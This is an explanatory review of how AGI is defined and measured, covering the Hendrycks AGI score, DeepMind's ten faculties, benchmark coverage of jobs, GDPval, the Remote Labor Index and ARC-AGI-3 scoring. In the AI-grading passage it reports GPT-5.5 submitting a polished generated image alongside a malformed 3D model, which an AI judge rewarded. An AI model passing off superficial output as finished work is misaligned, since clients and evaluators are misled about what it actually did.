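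Fourati used an earlier version of the GPT-5 profile, with a total of 58%. The average falls to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and practically zero at p = −0.5. At p = 0 the average is a geometric mean, which would be zero if any score were zero, but Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. With the profile that totals 57%, a floor of one-thousandth would give 31%, and a floor of one-billionth would give 8%. The overall figure is less sensitive to the floor, and a true zero would lower it only to about 22%.

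Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on one set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on another hard benchmark. This is weak support, because a benchmark's designers choose how hard it is, and GPT-5 might have scored 58% on easier puzzles.

The deeper argument for a strict average, that a general mind must be at least adequate at everything, does not fit people very well. A blind adult would get no points for visual processing and so have a geometric mean of zero, but hardly anyone would deny that she has general intelligence. Strict averages also depend on how finely one divides the mind. When Fourati applies them inside the domains as well, GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing drops to almost nothing because the model failed the subtests of rhythm, music and speech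 sounds. A domain with more subtests has more chances of a zero, and as the clock-reading rule shows, a zero may only mean that the system just missed the pass mark.

### Are equal weights fair?

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10 points partly to reward breadth and partly because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on other cognitive tests well, which would be a reason to weight it more heavily, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not be true of AI systems. They also say other weights could be reasonable.

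The choice of weights affects the total, but not dramatically. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would score 52%, and if mathematics counted double, it would score 61%. Doubling the weight of any one ability would not bring the score near 100% or down to GPT-4's level.

Because each domain has equal weight, the choice of domains determines how much each ability counts. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are separate domains, so what people learn at school counts for 30 of the 100 points. If the designers had combined these three into one domain of acquired knowledge and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 47% with the same abilities. The weights inside the domains are just as debatable. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, the same as planning. English grammar, spelling and punctuation are worth three points, while understanding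 what other people believe and want is worth two.

Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody has evidence for better ones. Such evidence would need to show how much each weakness limits a system in practice. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have not yet done most of this work. Until they do, the ten separate scores are more informative than any average of them.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

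Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total. Their list also has ten parts, which they call faculties, but they drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. This gives them a better chance of including abilities that almost everyone shares. Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech, movements or computer commands
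- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habit

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

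They propose a test in three stages. First, examiners give the system many tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty, and independent auditors check the tasks and the results. Next, a representative sample of adults does the same tasks. Finally, the examiners calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might, for instance, beat 95% of them at reasoning and 10% at learning, and the report would give both figures with margins of error.

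Comparing a system with the human median is better than using a pass mark chosen by researchers. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but being above the median in all ten at once is much harder. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would manage it. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 11 would. Either way, most adults would fail this version of "human level". A system could fall slightly below the median in one faculty and still have abilities as broad as most people's.

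Burnell and colleagues could not yet carry out their framework when they published it in March 2026, and the three profiles they show are of hypothetical systems. They found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so models may have been trained on them. Burnell and colleagues said they were working with academic researchers to build private tests for the areas with gaps.

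Those four gaps in existing tests cover four of the ten faculties, including the kind of learning that Chollet regards as the essence of intelligence. Developers can write and mark a thousand mathematics questions cheaply, but they have to set up a situation and let it unfold to find out whether a system can pick up a skill by watching somebody, notice that it has misunderstood a task or settle a disagreement.

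### Comparing the lists

The two lists of ten overlap only partly. The DeepMind list counts attention, learning and metacognition as separate abilities, while the AGI score covers them only through scattered tasks, such as the four points for not making things up. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it separately. They also include abilities that few people would think to test, such as forgetting outdated information and remembering to do something at the right time.

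The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score draw on 13 of the broad abilities in CHC theory. Fuller versions of the theory include four more that the score leaves out: tactile ability (telling things apart by touch), kinaesthetic ability (sensing the position and movement of one's own body), psychomotor ability (which includes strength, dexterity and aim) and smell. The score therefore covers 13 of 17 broad abilities, or about three-quarters, excluding emotional intelligence, which some versions list provisionally. This estimate is generous, because an ability counts as covered if the score includes any task for it.

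The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published AI capability indicators in 2025. There are nine scales, each with five levels, and the top level is roughly full human ability. Six of the scales cover mental abilities that also appear in the DeepMind list in some form: language, social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, vision, and a combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover creativity, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. The OECD placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

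José Hernández-Orallo, who co-designed the universal test, and his colleagues have compared AI with human occupations using a list of 14 abilities, including navigation, the coordination of senses and movement, and emotion and self-control. So the AGI score is unusual in leaving out the body almost entirely, and other experts could easily have chosen differently.

### Bodies and senses

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". This reasoning has some merit, since a brilliant person who cannot move would fail the coffee test.

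But the AGI score doesn't follow this rule consistently. It includes 10 points for vision and 10 for hearing, which also need sensors, as well as three for speaking in a natural voice without long delays and one for drawing with a mouse or closing browser tabs quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues allow a virtual mouse because they don't assume that an AGI has a body. They could also have allowed a virtual hand and tested whether the system could tie a knot in a simulation. Much of the difficulty of tying a knot is mental, because a person has to predict where the rope will go and correct the movement when it slips.

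Burnell and colleagues include motor control among the abilities under generation. They also mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature, and acknowledge that these could help a system that cooks or works in a factory. They leave out the details for now because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. That is reasonable for software that answers questions, but less so for a framework meant to cover the breadth of human cognition, especially as they criticise earlier tests for failing to do so. Someone making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen uses touch to tell whether a lid is stuck or a cup is about to slip.

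The AGI score has cultural gaps. The test's examples are all in English, and many assume an American upbringing, such as questions about the civil rights movement and the plots of Hollywood films. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the test to other languages and cultures. A well-educated adult in Jakarta might lose several points for reasons other than ability.

### Relationships and judgement

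Both groups include social abilities, but the AGI score mostly tests them through questions. Hendrycks and colleagues say that interpersonal skills appear throughout their list, with empathy in the commonsense questions, recognizing facial expressions in the image tasks, and understanding other people's beliefs under reasoning. One of their example questions is whether people would typically get angry at someone who burned children for fun. A system could answer every such question correctly and still be unable to calm an angry parent.

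The DeepMind list is better here because it includes cooperation, negotiation and persuasion, which require the system to do something with another person. But neither list has an entry for lasting relationships. Bringing up a child, teaching a struggling pupil for a year and regaining a colleague's trust after a quarrel all draw on memory, social understanding and self-control, but someone who has all three may still handle the relationship badly. The closest item in the AGI score is remembering a user's preferences after a week, which is worth one point. Lasting relationships are hard to test because a test of a year-long relationship takes a year, and by then the company has usually replaced the model.

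Practical judgement, which includes deciding what is worth doing and noticing when a request is a mistake, is also hard to find on either list. The AGI score gives one point for planning, and a typical task is to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip. The trip, the cities and the number of days are already decided. Burnell and colleagues come closer to covering judgement, because they count setting goals and resolving conflicts between them as executive functions.

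In the LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi*, a critic of the AGI score thinks that models like GPT-5 lack something most people have, but admits that it is hard to say what. The critic had a language model make a change and then asked whether it had been a good idea, and the model replied that it absolutely had not. The post compares this to a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you that it looks awful.

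The model gave the right verdict as soon as someone asked, so it did not lack knowledge in this case, but it failed to offer that verdict earlier. Burnell and colleagues would probably call this a problem of *propensity*, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. They leave propensities out of their ten faculties and say that testers need separate tools for them. If they are right, even a complete list of abilities would miss part of what people mean by good judgement, since an examiner who asks for the model's opinion has already decided that one is needed, which is the step the model missed.

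## How much of human work the tests cover

An economic definition of AGI avoids the argument over which mental abilities AGI must have. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, a system that does the accounts better than an accountant gets credit for accountancy, however it does the work.

The charter's "most" could mean most work by pay or by number of workers. In an economy of seven carers who each earn $30,000 and three engineers who each earn $100,000, a system that outperformed only the engineers would have mastered 59% of the work by pay but 30% by number of workers. Like Nilsson's employment test, both measures leave out unpaid work.

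To test this definition, a benchmark would have to sample most kinds of paid work, or a few kinds that represent the rest well. Researchers can check how close existing benchmarks come by comparing them with a list of jobs.

### Matching benchmarks to jobs

O\*NET, a Department of Labor database, is the standard US list of what people do in each occupation. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* to compare 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks all test *agents*, AI systems that work through a task in several steps, for example by clicking through a website or editing files.

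Wang and colleagues made two lists from O\*NET. One divides work into 23 *domains*, or families of jobs, such as law and management. The other contains 41 *skills*, which O\*NET calls work activities, in four groups: taking in information, mental processes, producing work and interacting with others. They then used GPT-5 to label each benchmark task with every domain and skill it involved. Most tasks were assigned to more than one domain.

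Many of the 72,342 tasks were close copies of each other. To save money, Wang and colleagues took tasks from the larger benchmarks in small batches and stopped when further batches added hardly any new categories, which left 10,288 tasks. People then checked a sample of GPT-5's choices of category. The paper's main text describes two annotators, 90 tasks and agreement of about 90%, while its appendix describes three graduate students, 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreement of 92% for domains and 93% for skills. Either result is respectable, but the students were marking answers GPT-5 had already given, and they might have agreed with it less often if they had chosen the categories themselves.

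Wang and colleagues count a category as covered if at least one task involves it. By this measure, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills. Those percentages match 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 work activities, so if that is how Wang and colleagues counted, ten job families do not appear in the sample.

### One task is enough

Suppose a list has five fields: programming, law, management, nursing and farming. A benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 98 are programming problems, one is a contract to review and one is a staff rota to plan. The benchmark has tasks in three of the five fields, so its coverage is 60%. Its coverage would also be 60% if the tasks were spread evenly over those three fields.

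A stricter measure would compare each field's share of the tasks with its share of jobs and add up the smaller shares. If each field employs a fifth of all workers, the lopsided benchmark scores 20% for programming and 1% each for law and management, or 22% in total, while the even one scores 60%. Wang and colleagues do not calculate this, but the distribution of tasks they report looks more like the lopsided benchmark.

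Most of the tasks belong to computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. One might expect this of tests for software, since a program cannot lay bricks. But Wang and colleagues also had a language model label each occupation's tasks as digital or physical, and three of the neglected domains turned out to be mostly digital:

| Domain | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples | Approximate number of examples |
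|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 270 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% | 60 |

These shares are out of 19,179 examples, which is more than the number of tasks in the sample, presumably because a task counts once for each of its domains. Law therefore counts as covered with about 60 examples, and it would have counted with only one.

The figure for skills overstates coverage even more, because O\*NET's work activities are so broad. "Getting information" could describe a clerk reading an email or a mechanic listening to an engine, and a benchmark that includes the email counts as covering the activity for both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly why purely digital benchmarks cover a wide range of skills.

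The benchmarks mostly test two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues stress that these account for less than 5% of employment when each skill is weighted by its importance in each job, although the separate figures they give, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. An average pair of the 41 skills on the list would account for 4.9%, so these two are about average in importance. More importantly, the benchmarks contain very little that tests skills for interacting with others, which nearly every job requires. The lists of mental abilities that psychologists and AI researchers have drawn up also include few skills of this kind.

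The tasks also tend to be short outside a few domains. Wang and colleagues broke records of agents at work into steps and found that most tasks had no more than six, except in computing, business and office work. A domain can count as covered even when the benchmarks contain only fragments of its work.

### What the mapping leaves out

Some of the gaps come from the choice of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues left out ordinary question-and-answer exams, and they say that single-step tests already cover many of the domains neglected by agent benchmarks well. The 0.3% for law therefore means that hardly anyone tests whether an agent can do legal work, although plenty of exams contain legal questions. The study includes only two benchmarks of physical work, partly because robotics tests usually involve small movements such as grasping, or simple instructions such as picking up trash. Wang and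 colleagues urge caution about their results on physical work.

The percentages also depend on the sampling. One office benchmark has 16,833 tasks but contributed only 300, about as many as some benchmarks a fiftieth of its size. The shares therefore reflect the kinds of benchmark people build more than the number of tasks they write. That is probably the better measure, since thousands of near-identical tasks add little, but a different rule for when to stop sampling would have produced different shares.

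Some tasks have no clear domain. Wang and colleagues give the example of building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work because of its subject or as computing because it involves programming. If GPT-5 tends to label such tasks as computing, the skew is somewhat smaller than it looks. But GPT-5 would have to mislabel a great many tasks to explain why law's share is only 0.3%.

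### GDPval

Two benchmarks from October 2025 start from paid work and try to sample it more fairly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the designers looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, happen on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and estate agents, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

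Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 per occupation. A typical task comes with reference files, requires a product such as a report, spreadsheet or slides, and takes an expert about seven hours. To grade a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and judge which is better. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

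Wang and colleagues found that GDPval had the broadest coverage of any benchmark they examined, at 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills, based on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the same tasks covered 26 of 41 work activities (63%) but only 208 of 1,470 more specific job tasks (14%), so the benchmark looks much narrower when work is divided more finely.

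GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, private personal data, specialised company software or unwritten knowledge picked up on the job. Its instructions also contain everything the model needs, whereas a new employee usually has to find out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

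In the October 2025 results, graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. This was the highest score of the seven models tested, but it predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra and is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The score also counts all losses equally. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing entries found most of them usable, or even better than the human version, but judged about 29% bad or catastrophic, and in some jobs one catastrophic mistake could outweigh the value of many good results.

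### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built their benchmark, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from freelance projects. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, removed those that didn't suit a standard test, and bought examples of past work from people in the rest. After cleaning these and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animations to advertise earbuds, a redesign of a flat from an old floor plan, and a browser game. The average project took a professional 29 hours, and half the projects cost $200 or less.

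Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, customer service, project management and other work with clients or colleagues, which would probably have lowered the score because agents would find it hard. They also left out content writing, which would have raised the score, because AI could already do many of those projects and testing them would show little. Filtering out work that AI can already do also lowered the early scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and it means that the automation rate is not an estimate of the share of remote work that AI can do.

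The 240 projects also don't match the real mix of freelance work. Video, 3D modelling and graphic design take up much of the benchmark, whereas Mazeika and colleagues concede that the actual jobs on Upwork lean more towards software. They argue that earlier benchmarks had too much software and writing, but their comparison uses the names of Upwork's categories rather than the jobs themselves.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The newest scores, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026), are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the top score as 16.1%.

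Part of this increase comes from a better harness rather than better models. The July agents had up to 24 hours per project, while some of the 2025 agents had a default limit of one hour. The July agents also had more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. The July scores may still be more relevant, since a firm that wanted to replace a freelancer would presumably use the best set-up it could get.

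In 2025, graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's in 39% of the GDPval comparisons, but GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects to a professional's standard. Although both tests were careful attempts to sample the economy, their estimates of how much human work GPT-5 could do differed by a factor of more than twenty.

The kind of work seems to explain the difference better than the length of the projects does. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, while the freelance projects often require the agent to look at a 3D model or listen to a recording and notice what is wrong with it. The freelance projects also took people about four times as long, but the Center for AI Safety found that newer models did no worse on the ones that took people longest. That finding fits poorly with the research group METR's time horizon, which rates AI by the length of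 task it can complete.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end.

### Easy to set, easy to mark

Wang and colleagues blame the skew towards programming on convenience. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that they can describe fully in writing and check automatically. Programming is ideal on both counts because a designer can take a reported bug in a real program, ask the agent to fix it and run the program's own tests on the result, at almost no cost.

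GDPval shows how much time expert grading takes. Each model attempted the 220 published tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At more than an hour per comparison, grading one model takes roughly a year of full-time work.

Test designers could save this money if an AI could do the grading. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index, using an AI judge that it had adjusted to agree with people's verdicts on four earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, whereas people had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. On a project to redesign a flat, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to discover this, and current agents are bad at doing that.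 The AI judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking progress.

*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, makes a broader version of Wang and colleagues' complaint. One of its examples is planning a child's summer. The planner has to find out what the child likes, fit camps around the holidays of friends and relatives, and decide when to press someone for an answer and when to assume one. A benchmark designer could check the dates automatically, but not whether the planner had bothered the grandparents too much.

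The essay also argues that AI improves fastest at tasks where success is easy to measure, because these are the easiest to train on. If so, the gaps in coverage are worse than random gaps would be, because the untested work is likely to be the work that AI does worst. An average over the tested work will then overstate AI's ability across all human work.

Tests probably leave out some work because it is confidential, not only because it is hard to mark. Mazeika and colleagues dropped most legal work because the files contain personal information, and GDPval has a similar rule. Managers' decisions are often confidential too, while programmers publish enormous amounts of code for anyone to use. A cheap and reliable automatic judge would help with animation and architecture, but test makers would still lack access to law firms' client files.

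### Does skill at programming carry over?

The best defence of the existing benchmarks is that programming differs from other occupations because it can be used to do their work. Accountants, architects and scientists all use software, and an agent that can write programs can produce a budget, a floor plan or an analysis of an experiment. Wang and colleagues accept that better programming could speed up many other kinds of work. On this view, computing should make up far more than 7.6% of the tasks.

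The Remote Labor Index offers some support. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety ran its agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two products made for programmers, adding the ability to see the screen and use a mouse. The agents achieved the highest scores so far on the index, whose projects are mostly design, video and other work outside software. But the models may also have become better at understanding images, and a longer time limit and a critic helped too, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from programming skill.

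Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied more than 6,000 tasks adapted from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI had improved gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Skills carrying over from one kind of work to another could explain this pattern, but so could developers training their models on many kinds of work separately. The study included only text-based tasks that a language model could handle, so it cannot show whether the improvement extends to the rest of a job.

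Skill on the tests seems most likely to carry over to other work when that work produces a file and the agent can tell whether the file is good. In 2025 agents did well on interactive charts, which they could build entirely in code, but badly on architecture and games, which they had to check visually. By July 2026 Fable 5 could make a much better 3D model of an engagement ring, but the Center for AI Safety still called the prongs that hold the stone unprofessional.

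The defence is weakest for work that consists mainly of dealing with people. Wang and colleagues count management as 88% digital, but writing an email to an employee who has missed three deadlines takes very little computer skill. The hard part is deciding whether to be strict, and programming benchmarks don't test that kind of decision. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't show whether programming skill helps with such work, because both exclude work that depends on talking to other people.

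## Tests of learning something new: the ARC-AGI series

Benchmarks of paid work test how well a system does a job, however its developers achieved that. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that such a test cannot show intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance.

Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They can also add training data. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, although it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

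As with exams, skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program. A person can only become good at chess by learning it, using abilities that would also let her learn other things.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks. For each task he considers how well the system ends up doing, how far it had to generalise, what it knew at the start and how much it had to experience on the way. Without some refinements, such as giving more weight to more valuable tasks, his formula is:

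intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the part of the solution that the system had before learning. *Experience* is the relevant new information it received while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is zero if the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works in the test, and it rises as the behaviour needed in the test differs more from that one. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

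Suppose two systems learn a newly invented card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1 and both reach a skill of 0.8, but system A needs experience of 0.3 to get there and system B needs 1.5. (Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information several times.)

A: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0

B: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.25

They play equally well, but by Chollet's definition A is four times as intelligent, at least on this game. If a programmer wrote a complete strategy into system C, then even if C never lost, it would have nothing left to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty and its intelligence would both be zero.

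Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. In practice, Chollet advises comparing people and machines on tasks that require the same priors and seeing which needs less experience.

He does not claim that this is the only valid definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. An experienced doctor may learn new things more slowly than her students and still be much better at diagnosing patients. By Chollet's definition, her diagnoses are skill, the product of learning she did years ago, but many people would still call them intelligent.

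### Core knowledge

To give people and machines the same starting point, Chollet uses a theory from developmental psychology. It holds that people are born with *core knowledge*, a small set of expectations about the world:

- Objects hold together, do not suddenly vanish, and affect each other only by touching.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers have an order, and one can add and subtract them.
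- Space has distances and directions, and one thing can be inside another.

Chollet acknowledges that psychologists have not settled the exact list. His tests are meant to require nothing beyond it, so they contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats.

A learner has to make assumptions, because a few examples fit countless rules. Suppose a puzzle shows a red square with a blue bar across the middle. A person sees one square behind a bar and looks for a rule about squares. A machine with no notion of an object might see two unrelated red patches and have to consider many rules that would never occur to a person. It would do badly on the puzzle even if it could learn very efficiently in a world without solid objects.

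Chollet's tests therefore measure human-like learning. He considers this unavoidable because a measure of intelligence has to apply to some range of tasks, and the human range is the only one researchers can currently assess in a meaningful way. His critics say that learning within that range should not be called general.

### Puzzles on a grid

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of 1,000 puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three example pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

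In one puzzle, each input contains several small shapes, and the output is the shape that appears most often. A solver has to work out this rule from the examples, and might first guess that the output is the largest shape, which fits the first example but not the next. The solver then counts the shapes in the test grid, chooses the output's height and width, and colours every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, but Chollet allowed three attempts.

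Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that nobody could prepare for them. He still worried, correctly, that programs might find unintelligent shortcuts. One is brute force, in which a program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fits the examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports on a competition run by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop. According to the report, brute force could in principle have scored 49% by 2020. The competition raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, not far above what brute force could have achieved four years earlier.

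ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that combine several steps. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the original ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the team that won that year's competition scored 24%. The competition limited computing power, and larger commercial models soon did better. According to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 52.9%, slightly above a human baseline of around 50%. The baseline may be low partly because some puzzles are ambiguous, so a person can find a sensible rule that the designers did not intend.

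In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation suspects that AI developers have found a way to gain skill at its puzzles through large amounts of training. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while reasoning about a puzzle. ARC uses the same numbering, but the model's instructions mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC. The model's training data therefore probably included ARC puzzles, which are public, but this does not show that Google generated millions more.

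### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation set up its own studio and made 135 small video games. It published 25 and kept the rest private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and a player has at most five keys, plus an undo key and a mouse click. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

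In the game cd82, for example, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a pattern. A successful player might go through these steps:

1. Try the keys, and find that one of them rotates the container.
2. Find that another key applies paint.
3. Rotate the container, apply paint again, and notice that its position decides which side the paint reaches.
4. Guess that the goal is to copy the pattern in the corner.
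5. Work out which turns and which coats of paint will reproduce the pattern, and carry them out.

Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all its levels. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero. It worked out by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and observed the paint by its sixth, but never combined the two into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, after mistaking cd82 for a game about sand or flooding a board with colour.

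These examples come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, for which the foundation reviewed 160 replays. It also found cases where a model succeeded without understanding the game. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The next level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, and Opus kept to the same assumption and made no progress. Finishing a level is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the game, which is one reason later levels count for more in the scoring.

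### Scoring by number of actions

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of *actions* (key presses and clicks) that the system took with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline to save money, so a slower system gets nothing for that level. A system that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, which can make up for a slow one, but the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

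Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

The score uses actions to represent the experience term in Chollet's formula, since a player learns about the game by acting. It does not account for priors. ARC Prize tries to control for these by making every game new and by keeping systems specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard. But if a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games without disclosing it, the model would get as much credit for each level as one that had never seen anything like them.

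### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid each person $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt and no instructions.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's result, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later switched to the median, partly because in at least one level a lucky early choice could set a standard that other players had no chance of meeting. The baseline for each level is now the median number of actions among only those who completed it. Only two of 14 players finished the game bp35, so the baseline for its final level depends on those two people.

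ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game. The designers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people finished. Web pages for individual games, such as ARC Prize's *Task wa30*, list humans at 100%, but only five of the 14 people who tried wa30 finished it. The figures for all 25 public games in the table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%.

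OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same recordings that the average tester would have scored 48%. This is compatible with the 100% figure, which is the share of games that humans solved, not the average person's score. If ten people each tried the same ten games and exactly two people finished each game, humans would have solved 100% of the games while the average person finished 20%. The 48% estimate is for the public games. The average tester would probably do worse on the private games, which are harder and which ARC Prize uses for its official scores.

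*momom2's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means analysing data in whatever way gives the desired result. The complaint is fair about the headline, which compares a model's average score with what the most successful people can do. But the gap was real, because the average tester's score of 48% was still far above every model's at launch.

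### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The gap narrowed quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026, at 0.5%, and GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then led with 30.2% until 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. These scores all come from ARC Prize's standard harness. Astra reached 99.9% in a harness with OpenAI's own features.

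The November 2026 paper *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports scores of 59.4% and 63.5% for the agent SARBLOH. These scores are not comparable with Astra's because SARBLOH played the 25 public games. ARC Prize never counts scores on public games as official, since developers can study the games in advance.

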